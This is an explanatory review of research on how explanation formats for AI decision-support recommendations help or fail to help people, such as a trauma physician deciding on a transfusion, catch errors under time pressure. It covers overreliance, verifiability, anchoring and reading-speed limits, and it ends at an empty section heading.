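# Explaining machine recommendations to people who must decide quickly

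## What a decision-maker needs from an explanation

A decision-support system is software that recommends an action or a judgment to a person who makes the final decision. The reasons given with a recommendation, in any form, are its rationale. In emergency medicine, aviation and military command, the person may have only seconds or minutes to accept or reject the recommendation. Researchers have asked whether a rationale can help that person catch wrong recommendations and still decide in time.

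A trauma physician treating a six-year-old girl hit by a car may have under a minute to accept or refuse a display's one-word recommendation, "transfuse". In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) put 35 clinicians in roughly this position, using simulated cases and a simulated system. Wrongly accepting or wrongly refusing can do harm. They note that patients often receive blood they do not need, and others bleed to death before any arrives.

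Suppose the recommendation is wrong because the monitor shows a systolic blood pressure of 68, alarmingly low for the patient's age, when her real pressure is near 100. Somebody put an adult cuff on her arm, and a cuff that is too large gives a low reading. The physician could see the problem if something prompted her to look at the cuff.

### Four aims of an explanation

People want explanations from such a system for at least four reasons. Its developers want clinicians to accept it, teachers want students to learn from it, investigators want to reconstruct months later how a decision was reached, and the physician at the bedside wants to judge whether this recommendation is right for this child.

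*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) repeats Tintarev and Masthoff's list of seven aims for explanations: transparency, scrutability (letting users tell the system it is wrong), trust, effectiveness, efficiency, persuasiveness and satisfaction. Some of these aims conflict. For example, a more transparent system can lose trust if users dislike what they see. Nunes and Jannach's review, *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support* (2020), found that some works set out to build trust, while others expected it as a side effect of transparency.

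What an explanation must do depends on its aim. If the aim is acceptance, it only has to convince people, which it can do as easily for a wrong recommendation as for a right one. If the aim is teaching, even a false explanation can help. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, the computer scientist William Clancey recalls that medical students learned to picture bacteria eating glucose to remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis. Biologists have discredited the picture, but it still works as a memory aid. An auditor needs to know what the system actually did, but has weeks to find out. Someone who must decide quickly needs an explanation that helps them judge the recommendation in hand, which is the subject from here on.

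Before their experiment, Mastrianni and colleagues asked 19 physicians at one children's hospital what a transfusion display should contain. Seventeen wanted the recommended intervention, 15 wanted the probability that the patient would receive it, and 15 wanted the patient information behind the output. Only three wanted details of how developers had built the model, and only three wanted its performance record. The survey was small, only a quarter of those invited replied, and what people ask for may not be what helps them.

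### Legible and faithful

A rationale is legible when its intended reader can follow it and find an error in it within the time available. A ten-page record can therefore be legible to an auditor but useless to a physician who must decide quickly. Work on language models tends to use the word more loosely. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) treats legibility as how easy a chain of reasoning is to read and understand. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) scores length, repetition and backtracking, and tests whether a weaker model can continue a half-finished chain. Brevity surely helps a hurried reader, but a mistake can still be hard to find in a short text.

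A rationale is faithful when it reports what led the system to its output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the rationale. In the paper's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a plausible explanation and takes it for the model's real reasoning. The same could happen in the girl's case. If the pressure reading drove the output but the rationale cites her tender abdomen, the physician presses the abdomen, finds it tender and orders blood. A faithful rationale would at least have pointed the physician to the reading.

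An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would perform better with these highlights, because highlighted punctuation would warn them not to trust the answer, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached it. So better user performance doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. Readers can't tell by inspecting the explanation either. Even researchers have only indirect tests, whose results can vary across tasks and models, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

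### Why more trust is not enough

There are four ways the physician's decision can turn out when the display shows "transfuse".

| | She accepts | She refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation right** | The girl gets blood she needs | Underreliance: a bleeding child goes without |
| **Recommendation wrong** | Overreliance: the girl gets blood she does not need | The physician has caught the error |

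Overreliance means accepting a wrong recommendation, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour that an observer can count. People may distrust a system but have to use it anyway, or trust it highly because it tends to agree with them. In either case, their level of trust doesn't show whether they accept right recommendations and reject wrong ones.

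Higher acceptance can look like success even when people are no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. Suppose a system is right in 75 cases out of 100, and a physician accepts 60% of its recommendations whether or not they are right. She accepts 45 right ones and refuses 10 wrong ones, for 55 correct decisions. If a friendlier display raises her acceptance to 80% but she still can't tell right from wrong, she makes 65 correct decisions but catches only 5 errors instead of 10. In general, if the system is right with probability *p* and the person accepts at rate *a* regardless, the share of correct decisions is *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*), which rises with *a* whenever *p* is above one half.

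*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 adults with experience of buying or evaluating used cars judged whether asking prices were reasonable. They were given advice that GPT-5.1 had generated beforehand and that was right 75% of the time. They had no deadline and had to look at each car for at least 20 seconds. One group saw only the overall verdict. The group with the richest display also saw separate verdicts from the photographs and from the specifications, each verdict with a written explanation.

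| Share of all decisions | Verdict only | Richest display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 50.8% | 58.0% |
| Right advice refused (underreliance) | 24.2% | 17.0% |
| Wrong advice accepted (overreliance) | 14.1% | 16.1% |
| Wrong advice refused | 10.9% | 8.9% |

Participants decided correctly 61.8% of the time with the plain display and 66.9% with the richest one, but they accepted more wrong advice as well as more right advice. Acceptance of right advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, and acceptance of wrong advice rose from 56.2% to 64.6%, although the drop in caught errors was not statistically significant across the four groups. A useful explanation should widen the gap between these two rates, which grew from 11.6 points to 12.8. Anyone who had accepted every recommendation unread would have scored 75%, higher than any group's average.

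Whether it is worse to reject a correct answer or act on an incorrect one also depends on the setting. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that overreliance is worse for community health workers. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training and her supervisors, while one who acts on an incorrect answer may give the wrong dose. That reasoning does not apply when a child is bleeding and rejecting a correct answer may mean the child gets no blood.

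The four-cell table leaves out what the person thought beforehand. A physician who had already decided to transfuse counts as accepting the recommendation even if it had no influence on the decision. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed therefore used a decision-first procedure, in which people commit to an answer before they see the recommendation, rather than an advice-first one. Recording the first answer lets researchers count how often people who were initially wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who were initially right rejected wrong advice.

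For numerical judgments, the usual measure is the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice, divided by the distance between the two. If the physician first puts the chance that the girl needs blood at 30%, the display shows 70%, and she settles on 40%, she has moved 10 points out of 40, a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully. The measure does not depend on whether the advice was good. Here the display's figure was unreliable because the girl was wearing the wrong cuff, so even a weight of 0.25 was too high.

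### The main formats

The examples below, all invented, show the same mistaken recommendation in six formats, along with a seventh display that makes no recommendation.

| Format | What the physician sees |
|---|---|
| Highlighted inputs | "Transfuse", with the pressure (68) and the pulse (140) in red |
| Rule | "If a six-year-old with a blunt injury has a systolic pressure below 82, transfuse" |
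| Similar past cases | "Of the 20 most similar children on record, 15 received blood" |
| Why this and not that | "Transfuse rather than observe, because the pressure is 68; at 82 or above, observe" |
| Written rationale | "Low pressure and a fast pulse after a blow to the abdomen suggest internal bleeding, so transfuse now" |
| Full reasoning trace | Pages of text that weigh shock against pain, question the pressure reading, drop the question and end at "transfuse" |
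| Information synthesis | Pressure 102 in the ambulance and 68 now, pulse 140, abdomen tender, child alert and talking |

Highlighting the blood pressure in red draws the physician's attention to it but doesn't show whether the reading is accurate. The "why this and not that" format helps a little more because it shows that the recommendation depends entirely on that one number, so the physician knows what to recheck. Past cases are less useful here than they seem, because the system chose them for their similarity to a false reading. A child who received blood also did not necessarily need it, so Mastrianni and colleagues had two physicians reassess the need for blood in each candidate case.

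A written rationale is easy to read and presents the case for its conclusion, as GPT-5.1's did in the used-car experiment. A reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer, may contain the doubt that the physician needs, but she would have to find it. At about four words a second, she can read 120 words in thirty seconds. The traces in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026), collected from a small model in its "thinking" mode on mathematics problems, ran from hundreds of steps to more than a thousand. The wording also doesn't reliably show which steps mattered. One trace contained two nearly identical self-checks, of which one left the model's chance of reaching its final answer unchanged and the other raised it from about 52% to 94%.

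Information synthesis selects and organises the relevant facts without recommending an action. In the girl's case, it shows the collapse in her blood pressure alongside the observation that she is alert and talking, and the mismatch might prompt a second measurement. Mastrianni and colleagues also tried a layout that separated the facts for an intervention from the facts against it, and several of the physicians they interviewed preferred displays that marked abnormal values and changes over time. The physician has to draw all the inferences herself, but the designer still decides what she sees. One surgical resident worried that the display would emphasise the wrong information.

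A different format would work better for a different error. If the developers had copied an adult threshold into the rule, printing the rule would expose the mistake immediately, but a list of vital signs would not.

### MYCIN and the printed rule

Programs have long used rules to explain their advice. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised on treating infections by chaining several hundred if-then rules. When it asked a question, such as whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, the physician could type WHY. The program then printed the rule it was trying to apply, separating the conditions already met from those still open. Typing WHY again brought up the next rule in the chain. Typing HOW showed which rule, or which of the physician's own earlier answers, had established a fact. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, first published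 in 1977, Scott, Clancey and colleagues thought that printing the rules could be a sufficient explanation where they adequately show why the program acted.

When Clancey tried to turn MYCIN into a tutor for medical students, he was surprised by how little its printed rules helped them. His best-known example is the rule against prescribing tetracycline to a child under eight. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalled that he understood every word of the rule but had no idea why it was correct. The drug settles in growing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. A physician who knows this can set the rule aside when an infection threatens a child's life and no other drug will work, but MYCIN did not contain the reason, so its printed rule omitted it. The printed rule was short and faithful to how MYCIN produced its output, but a reader could not use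 it to tell when that output was wrong. Clancey was writing about students, who lack the medical background. An experienced physician can often supply the missing reason from memory, although Clancey found that physicians also often struggled to say why a rule they followed was right.

### Three kinds of time pressure

Time pressure is a time limit or a penalty for delay that makes people decide sooner than they otherwise would. Its effect on how people use a rationale depends heavily on its form.

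Under a hard deadline, a person must decide by a fixed moment. Time spent reading carries no penalty if they still answer in time, but a rationale that takes longer to check than the time left is worthless. Mastrianni and colleagues set a hard deadline with a countdown clock that ran out thirty seconds after the spoken case report ended.

Someone working through a queue of cases has no fixed time limit for any single decision. A triage nurse with eleven people in the waiting room can spend five minutes on one recommendation, but the other ten then wait longer. She needs rationales that are quick to check on average and that help her see which cases deserve a longer look.

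The third kind is a situation that worsens while one waits, as when the girl really is bleeding. Every second of checking then does some harm, which may increase steeply, and no clock shows when checking has stopped being worthwhile. Waiting also brings information, such as a second pressure reading or the result of an examination. The same trade-off applies to the timing of the system's recommendation, since an early one rests on less evidence and a late one may arrive after the team has committed itself. Experiments usually replace this pressure with a deadline, which is far easier to run. The trauma study used recorded patients, whose condition did not worsen while a clinician hesitated.

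## Theory: when a rationale is worth the time it takes to check

A person who receives a recommendation can accept it, check it, or ignore it and work out the answer alone. Checking means using the rationale to judge the recommendation, which takes time and effort. Theories from economics, computer science and psychology help predict when people will check and which rationales make checking worth the effort.

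### Checking as a choice

By 2022, many experiments had found that explanations left overreliance unchanged or made it worse. Some researchers blamed cognitive bias or misplaced trust. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued instead that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of a right answer, perhaps without noticing. If so, a rationale should reduce overreliance only if checking it is much easier than doing the task. In earlier experiments, checking was often not much easier. For instance, checking a list of the ingredients in a photographed meal takes about as much effort as guessing its calories.

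They tested this by showing online workers a maze with four possible exits and asking them to find the real one, with no time limit. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the recommendation. Others also saw the proposed route, either drawn on the maze or written out as a list of steps ("left, up, right"). Whenever the recommendation was wrong, the route went through a wall.

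| Study | What varied | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maze size (10×10, 25×25, 50×50), with or without a drawn route | 340 | The drawn route reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes |
| 2 | Drawn or written route | 170 new, 170 from study 1 | Overreliance was higher with the written route in medium and large mazes |
| 3 | How obvious the display made an error, large mazes only | 31 new, 255 from studies 1 and 2 | Overreliance was 0% when the route turned blue after crossing a wall |
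| 4 | Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | 114 | The higher bonus reduced overreliance, and so did the drawn route |
| 5 | How much of a 100-credit reward people would give up to have a route | 76 | A drawn route was worth about 17 credits more in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more than a written route |

The written route contained the same information as the drawn one but worked no better than having no route. Tracing a long list of turns through a large grid is nearly as much work as solving the maze. The paper reports effects as coefficients from a statistical model, so it is hard to tell how many errors the drawn route prevented.

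The 0% in study 3 is less impressive than it looks. It comes from only 15 people, who each saw three wrong recommendations. The computer could turn the route blue only because it already had information that the route was illegal, and a real system with that information would not have recommended the exit. The drawn routes were also ideal rationales, since every wrong one contained a visible error.

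Vasconcelos and colleagues had earlier begun two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages with the proposed answer highlighted. They stopped both early because the effects looked small. They reasoned that people could skim even five paragraphs for the key words, so the highlight saved little work. That fits the theory, but they decided that the task was too easy only after seeing the results. To use the theory to predict failures as well as explain them, researchers need to measure effort beforehand.

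### A worked example

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a physician will accept a recommendation unless checking changes her mind. Checking is worthwhile if

*e·d·L − (1 − e)·f·L > c·t*

Here *e* is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *d* the chance that checking exposes the error, and *f* the chance that checking leads the decision-maker to reject good advice. *L* is the loss from a wrong decision, *c* the loss from each second of delay, and *t* the number of seconds that checking takes.

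Let *e* = 0.2, *d* = 0.5, *f* = 0.05 and *L* = 100. Checking prevents an expected loss of 10 points by catching errors and causes an expected loss of 4 by spoiling right decisions, for a net gain of 6. If checking takes 40 seconds and each second loses her 0.1 points, she loses 4 points to the delay and should check. At 0.5 points a second she loses 20, and should accept the recommendation without checking the rationale. A rationale that she can check in 10 seconds reduces that loss to 5, which makes checking worthwhile again.

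A rationale that is quick to check may still not be worth checking. If a persuasive rationale lowers *d* to 0.2, checking prevents 4 points of loss and causes 4, so it has no net benefit even if it takes no time. Checking can also do harm when the system is very accurate. With *e* = 0.05 and the original *d*, it prevents 2.5 points of loss and causes 4.75. The result also depends on how harmful each mistake is. If wrongly withholding blood from a bleeding child is three times as harmful as giving blood she doesn't need, checking a "transfuse" recommendation prevents 10 points of loss but causes 12.

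The meaning of the right-hand side depends on the kind of time pressure. In a queue, *c* is the harm to the people waiting, and when a patient is getting worse, it rises over time. Under a hard deadline, *c* may be zero, but *t* has to fit into the time left. *Counting the Bandages*, a preprint by the independent researcher Lijo (2026), treats checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error within a time *V* is 1 − e^(−*V*/κ), where e is the mathematical constant, not the error rate, and κ is the average time it takes to find an error. In 30 seconds, a reader who needs 40 seconds on average would catch 53% of errors, and one who needs 10 seconds would catch 95%. Real checking may be less uniform than this. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) assumes that the first checks catch obvious errors and that deeper ones, such as redoing a calculation, take more and more effort.

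People can only act on the error rate they believe in. In one of Lijo's examples, a checker needs five minutes on average to find an error and thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are. He spends about 12 fewer minutes on each task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the time spent fixing missed errors later is included. A checker who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are loses only about 7 minutes. Lijo's experiment used AI reviewers, so it doesn't show that people behave this way. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, provides some indirect evidence. Participants who trusted the system less used the underlying evidence more, and one said they had to check its claims because they didn't trust it.

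*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) derives the best policy for someone who has a rough signal of whether an answer is right and can also run a reliable but more demanding check. They should accept the answer when the signal is clearly good, reject it when the signal is clearly bad, and run the check in between. If wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting are each five times as bad as having to run the check, they should run it when the answer has a 20% to 80% chance of being right. That range narrows as the check becomes more demanding, and disappears once a mistake is only twice as bad as having to check.

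Someone who sensibly skips a check will sometimes accept a wrong recommendation, and an experimenter will count that as overreliance. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to judging reliance by outcomes. They would call it appropriate when the person had good reason to expect the system to outperform them. Under time pressure, a rise in overreliance as measured by outcomes may therefore mean that people are using their time well.

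### How much a person can read

Reading speed sets a lower limit on *t* for any written rationale. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At that speed, a person can read 119 words in thirty seconds, but a 1,500-word reasoning trace takes over six minutes, before any checking. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, according to *Does reading speed matter?*, so the trace would take most of them about five to eight and a half minutes.

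In the worked example, checking was worth 6 points. If each second of checking loses 0.1 points, the physician can spend up to 60 seconds on it, enough to read 238 words if she does nothing else. At 0.5 points a second, she can spend up to 12 seconds, enough for about 48 words. She also needs some of that time to compare the text with the patient, so a usable rationale would be shorter still.

Reading faster would not help much. Brysbaert found no evidence that people have different "gears" for reading, apart from the difference between reading a text and scanning it. Scanning worked for the Wikipedia questions because people knew which words to look for. A physician who doesn't yet suspect the blood-pressure cuff has no reason to scan a trace for the word "cuff". Reading the rationale aloud to her would free her eyes but would normally take longer, since people read aloud at about 183 words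 a minute. Speeding up the speech would help only up to a point, since *A Lingering Question Addressed* reports that the most efficient listening rate is very close to the silent reading rate.

### Explanations that let people verify the answer

A short rationale can be impossible to check. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation. Showing how the system reached its answer usually doesn't make that possible. For a single decision, they consider verifiability more important than faithfulness.

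Their main example is a maze. Finding a way through takes a long search, but anyone can follow a drawn route and see whether it hits a wall. Similarly, for a large class of problems that computer scientists call NP-complete, finding a solution may take extremely long but checking a proposed one is quick. One example is colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbours match.

Even in a maze, the check can prove only that a way out exists. If the suggested route is illegal, another route may still be legal. The check's usefulness also depends on the question. If someone asks which of three exits is closest, a route to the recommended exit is little help, because one of the others might be closer. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest route to each of the three exits would work.

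Researchers compiled 29 earlier results and asked whether people given AI advice with explanations had done better than either people or the AI alone. They judged that the explanation let people verify the advice in five cases, and in all five, people with explanations did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24 cases, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but so did people who saw only recommendations and confidence scores, so the explanations may have added nothing.

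This pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations as verifiable or unverifiable themselves, knowing the results. They counted a written rationale for questions about long documents as unverifiable in one study and an interactive one as verifiable in another. Their standard of success is also demanding, since an explanation that helps a physician catch more errors has done some good even if the system alone would have been more accurate. And verifiability can't be sufficient, because the highlighted Wikipedia answers were easy to verify and still made little difference. As Vasconcelos and colleagues say, checking has to take less effort than doing the task. *The Checking Problem* (2026) applies the same reasoning to companies and concludes that AI is worthwhile for work such as extracting fields from documents, but not where checking takes nearly as much effort as deciding.

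Many decisions have no quick check. Nothing in a defendant's file settles whether he will reoffend, and none of the three studies of reoffending in Fok and Weld's table found that the team did better. The price of a used car is also hard to check quickly. In the experiment by Mishra and colleagues, adding written explanations raised acceptance of right advice by about five points but did not measurably change how often people rejected wrong advice, as one would expect if the explanations gave people reasons to agree but no way to check the price. Cited sources may help more than explanations. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which explanations from a language model increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike, while cited sources were associated with less overreliance.

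The case of the girl hit by a car falls in between. The physician can't tell from any single observation whether she needs blood, but can see at a glance whether the cuff fits. A rationale can let someone disprove a premise without letting them verify the conclusion. Fok and Weld accept that this can help, for instance when a system diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a spot outside the lung. They think it rarely does, because systems often make mistakes for believable reasons and sometimes reach the right answer for bad ones. In the second case, the person who spots the bad reason still has to solve the problem from scratch. A physician who finds that the cuff is the wrong size knows the reading is unreliable, but still has to find out whether the girl is bleeding, and has less time to do it.

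Catching errors is worth more to people who can do the task themselves. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose answers anyone can verify perfectly. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would reach 82% with its help, and someone who is 50% accurate would reach 55%. Both would reject every wrong answer and then solve the problem themselves. Under a deadline, the figures would be lower for anyone who had no time left to solve the problem after checking.

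### Anchoring

Psychologists have found that seeing a recommendation changes a person's own judgment, whereas cost-benefit accounts treat it only as something to accept or reject. Anchoring is the tendency to start from the first number or answer one sees and adjust too little. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to Tversky and Kahneman's work in 1974. It also draws on a later account by Lieder and colleagues, in which people make a reasonable trade-off by stopping once an answer seems good enough, because each further adjustment takes time. If that is right, time pressure should make anchoring worse.

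Rastogi and colleagues model anchoring as a weight on the AI's recommendation. In their model, a person multiplies the odds from the evidence, the recommendation and their prior belief, and anchoring raises the recommendation's odds to a power greater than one. Suppose a physician has no prior leaning, the evidence is 3 to 1 against transfusing, and a "transfuse" recommendation should count as 2 to 1 in favour. The combined odds are 2 to 3 in favour, so she should reject the recommendation. If anchoring leads her to square the recommendation's odds, the combined odds become 4 to 3 in favour and she accepts it.

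Order then matters a great deal. The physician who moved ten points from her own estimate of 30% towards the display's 70% ended at 40%. Had she seen the display first and adjusted by the same ten points, she would have ended at 60%. Her own estimate is an anchor too, so deciding first reduces the harm from a wrong recommendation but also the benefit from a right one.

The theory also predicts that a rationale giving only reasons for a wrong recommendation won't help her move away from it. She needs a reason to keep adjusting, such as the girl being alert and talking, and she needs it early. Information synthesis gives her no recommendation to anchor on.

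If adjustment takes time, someone with limited time should spend it where the system is most likely to be wrong. Rastogi and colleagues prove that the best rule is to give the minimum time to high-confidence recommendations and the remaining time to low-confidence ones. The proof assumes that extra time improves decisions only when the system's confidence is low. It also requires that the system's confidence reflect its accuracy, so they advise keeping the minimum above zero. In their experiments, participants rejected wrong advice more often with 25 seconds than with 10.

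### Recognition-primed decisions

Experienced people may decide without comparing options. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, studied how commanders made decisions at fires. They found signs that a commander had compared two or more options in fewer than 12% of cases. In over 80%, the commander had recognised a familiar type of situation and taken the action that normally goes with it. The researchers called this the recognition-primed decision model. *Fire Fighting in Canada* cites Klein's later estimate that commanders make 80% of their decisions in under a minute, and says they quickly test the first option against the situation and adopt it unless something rules it out.

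Tissington (2004), in *Command decisions*, says that recognising a situation brings four things to mind: plausible goals, the cues that matter, typical actions and expectations of what will happen next. The expectations are the most useful for catching errors. A commander who takes a fire for an ordinary kitchen fire expects water to knock it back, and if it doesn't, he has misread the situation. Klein (1995), in *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, presents the model as a description of what people actually do, and says it can also help explain bad decisions.

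A rationale for such a person should therefore consist of a few familiar cues and an expectation they can test. "If she is bleeding, her pressure should still be low on a second reading" takes about four seconds to read and gives the physician a next step. A list of numerical weights for twenty variables wouldn't match anything the physician recognises. A comparison of several treatments would require a way of deciding that experts seldom use under pressure.

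Recognition can also make a wrong rationale more convincing. Low blood pressure and a fast pulse after a blow to the abdomen are textbook signs of internal bleeding, so a physician who sees only those three cues can easily recognise the pattern. A display that also included the cue that doesn't fit would be safer. A trainee with few patterns in memory may not notice the misfit even then, and probably needs an explanation of why it matters.

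### Predictions for a hard deadline

None of these theories was written as a guide to designing displays for a thirty-second decision, but each has implications for format and order.

| Theory | Format | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit | Whatever is quickest to check compared with doing the task; long text is no better than none | Advice-first, if checking is quicker than deciding alone |
| Verifiability | Evidence that settles the answer, or exposes a false premise; where neither exists, leave the rationale out | No direct prediction |
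| Anchoring | Facts against the recommendation as well as for it | Decision-first, or at least facts before the recommendation |
| Recognition-primed decisions | A few familiar cues, including any that don't fit, and a testable expectation | Decision-first costs experts little, since they form a view within seconds anyway |

The theories conflict over whether people should form their own answer before seeing the recommendation. Deciding first protects them from anchoring on it, but makes them do the whole task, which a checkable rationale was supposed to spare them. They recover some of that time because they need to check the rationale only when the recommendation differs from their own answer. With thirty seconds to decide, an experienced trauma physician might form a first view in five and have 25 left to resolve a disagreement, while a trainee could use all thirty on the first view and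 never get to the recommendation.

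## Experiments without a deadline: which explanation formats help people catch errors

When people have no deadline, they can read a whole rationale, compare it with the case and still work out the answer themselves. A format that doesn't help them catch errors then is unlikely to help a physician who has thirty seconds to decide, and one that does help may still take too long to use. The most informative experiments include a group that sees the recommendation without an explanation, because only a comparison with that group shows what the explanation adds.

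### Explanations raise acceptance of right and wrong advice

In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had online workers judge whether reviews were positive or negative, or answer law-school admission test questions, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Some workers saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. Workers did better with the AI than alone, but the explanations did not add to that gain. The explanations made workers more likely to accept the recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Matching the AI's accuracy to the workers' made this a fair test, because with a much more accurate AI, higher acceptance alone would have raised the number of correct decisions.

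Later studies did not settle the matter. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) cites four studies in which explanations failed to improve reliance, five in which they increased overreliance, and three in which they helped. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of people alone and the AI alone. The losses came mainly from decision tasks, and explanations made no detectable difference. However, an average over many kinds of explanation can hide the benefit of a good format.

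The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues fits this pattern and used a far more capable language model. Written explanations helped people accept right advice but not reject wrong advice (40.0% rejected it without an explanation and 37.7% with one). The explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 percentage points when they accompanied an overall verdict, and by 3.8 points when they accompanied separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications. The combined estimate only just reached statistical significance, apparently on a one-sided test.

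### Highlighted inputs

Highlighting the inputs that mattered most to a system is one of the most common formats in this research. Zhang and colleagues tested when it helps. In June 2023, they asked 200 people with university degrees to read short biographies and choose each person's profession from a list of five, such as surgeon, physician or professor. A simple text classifier proposed an answer above each biography. For 97 participants, coloured highlights marked the words that counted most for and against that answer. The other 103 saw the answer without highlights. Each participant received 14 correct recommendations and five wrong ones, with no feedback and no time limit.

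The researchers measured the difficulty of a biography by how much people disagreed about it when they had no AI. If *a* is the share of people who chose the most popular answer, the difficulty is

*d* = 1 − (*a* − 0.2) / 0.8

Difficulty is 1 when people guess randomly among the five options (*a* = 0.2) and 0 when they all agree. The biographies with wrong recommendations ranged in difficulty from 0.1, where about 92% of people agreed, to 0.66, where about 47% did.

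On easy biographies, people who saw highlights accepted fewer wrong recommendations than people who saw only the answer. The benefit shrank as the biographies got harder, and on the hardest ones people with highlights accepted slightly more wrong recommendations. Even on easy biographies, when the recommendation was wrong, both groups chose the wrong profession more often than people who had no AI.

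The evidence for this pattern is fairly weak. The interaction between highlights and difficulty was significant for acceptance of wrong advice (*p* = 0.039) but not for accuracy (*p* = 0.118). When the researchers grouped the biographies into easy, medium and hard, they found no significant difference within any group in how much each display raised acceptance of wrong answers. Their model also accounted for differences between participants, but the only difference it accounted for between the 14 biographies was difficulty, so a few unusual biographies could have produced much of the trend.

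The result seems to contradict the maze experiments, in which a drawn route helped most when the maze was large, but the two studies used different kinds of difficulty. A large maze takes more work but still has one answer that anyone can confirm. A hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, but it fits more than one profession, and knowing which words the classifier used doesn't show which one is right. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people need some idea of the answer before they can use highlights to check a recommendation.

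A physician who sees the injured girl's blood pressure in red may well question the reading if the girl is plainly alert and comfortable. If the girl's other signs are mixed, the physician learns from the red figure only that the system relied on a number she already found alarming.

The participants also worked quickly, even without a deadline. They took an average of 16.5 minutes to complete the study, or at most 33 seconds for each of the 30 biographies, which is close to the time limit in the trauma experiment. They had little reason to slow down, since they earned a bonus of only one penny for each correct answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that a larger bonus reduced overreliance, so better-paid participants might have benefited more from the highlights.

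In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tested why the same explanation might both prevent and cause errors. They asked 200 online participants whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. They trained a model that was 98% accurate on this task, then altered some of its inputs so that half of its recommendations were wrong. About half of the participants also saw how much a few features of the car had contributed to the model's answer. The researchers counted helpful switches, from a wrong first answer to right advice, and harmful switches, from a right first answer to wrong advice.

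Participants made an average of 0.6 helpful switches and 1.0 harmful ones over the twelve cars, so the advice did slightly more harm than good. The researchers then used a statistical model to relate harmful switches to how transparent people thought the AI was.

| Path from perceived transparency to harmful switches | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through greater trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
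| Through holding the AI responsible for the outcome | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent made fewer harmful switches. But people who found the AI more transparent also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and both went with more harmful switches. On balance, finding the AI more transparent went with more harmful switches. None of the paths to helpful switches was significant.

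These opposing effects are plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish them. The researchers randomised only whether people saw an explanation. They measured transparency, trust and responsibility in a questionnaire after the last car, so someone who had followed the AI often may have rated it as competent to justify having done so. The correlations in the paper imply that people with explanations made about 0.3 more harmful switches over the twelve cars, and about 0.1 more helpful ones, than people without them. With 200 participants, both differences could be due to chance.

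Highlights can also give people a bad reason to reject advice. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes research by De-Arteaga and others in which participants suspected gender bias when an explanation highlighted words about gender. They were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI than when the explanation highlighted words relevant to the task, but these overrides were no more accurate. An explanation can look biased or sensible whether or not the recommendation is correct.

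*The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) compared several formats for explaining predictions about business processes. Showing which inputs mattered seemed to reduce agreement with an inaccurate system, while explanations generally had little influence on agreement with an accurate one. This is encouraging, since it is what a useful explanation should do, but the paper presents the first effect only as a possibility.

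### Written rationales in the MIT Solve experiment

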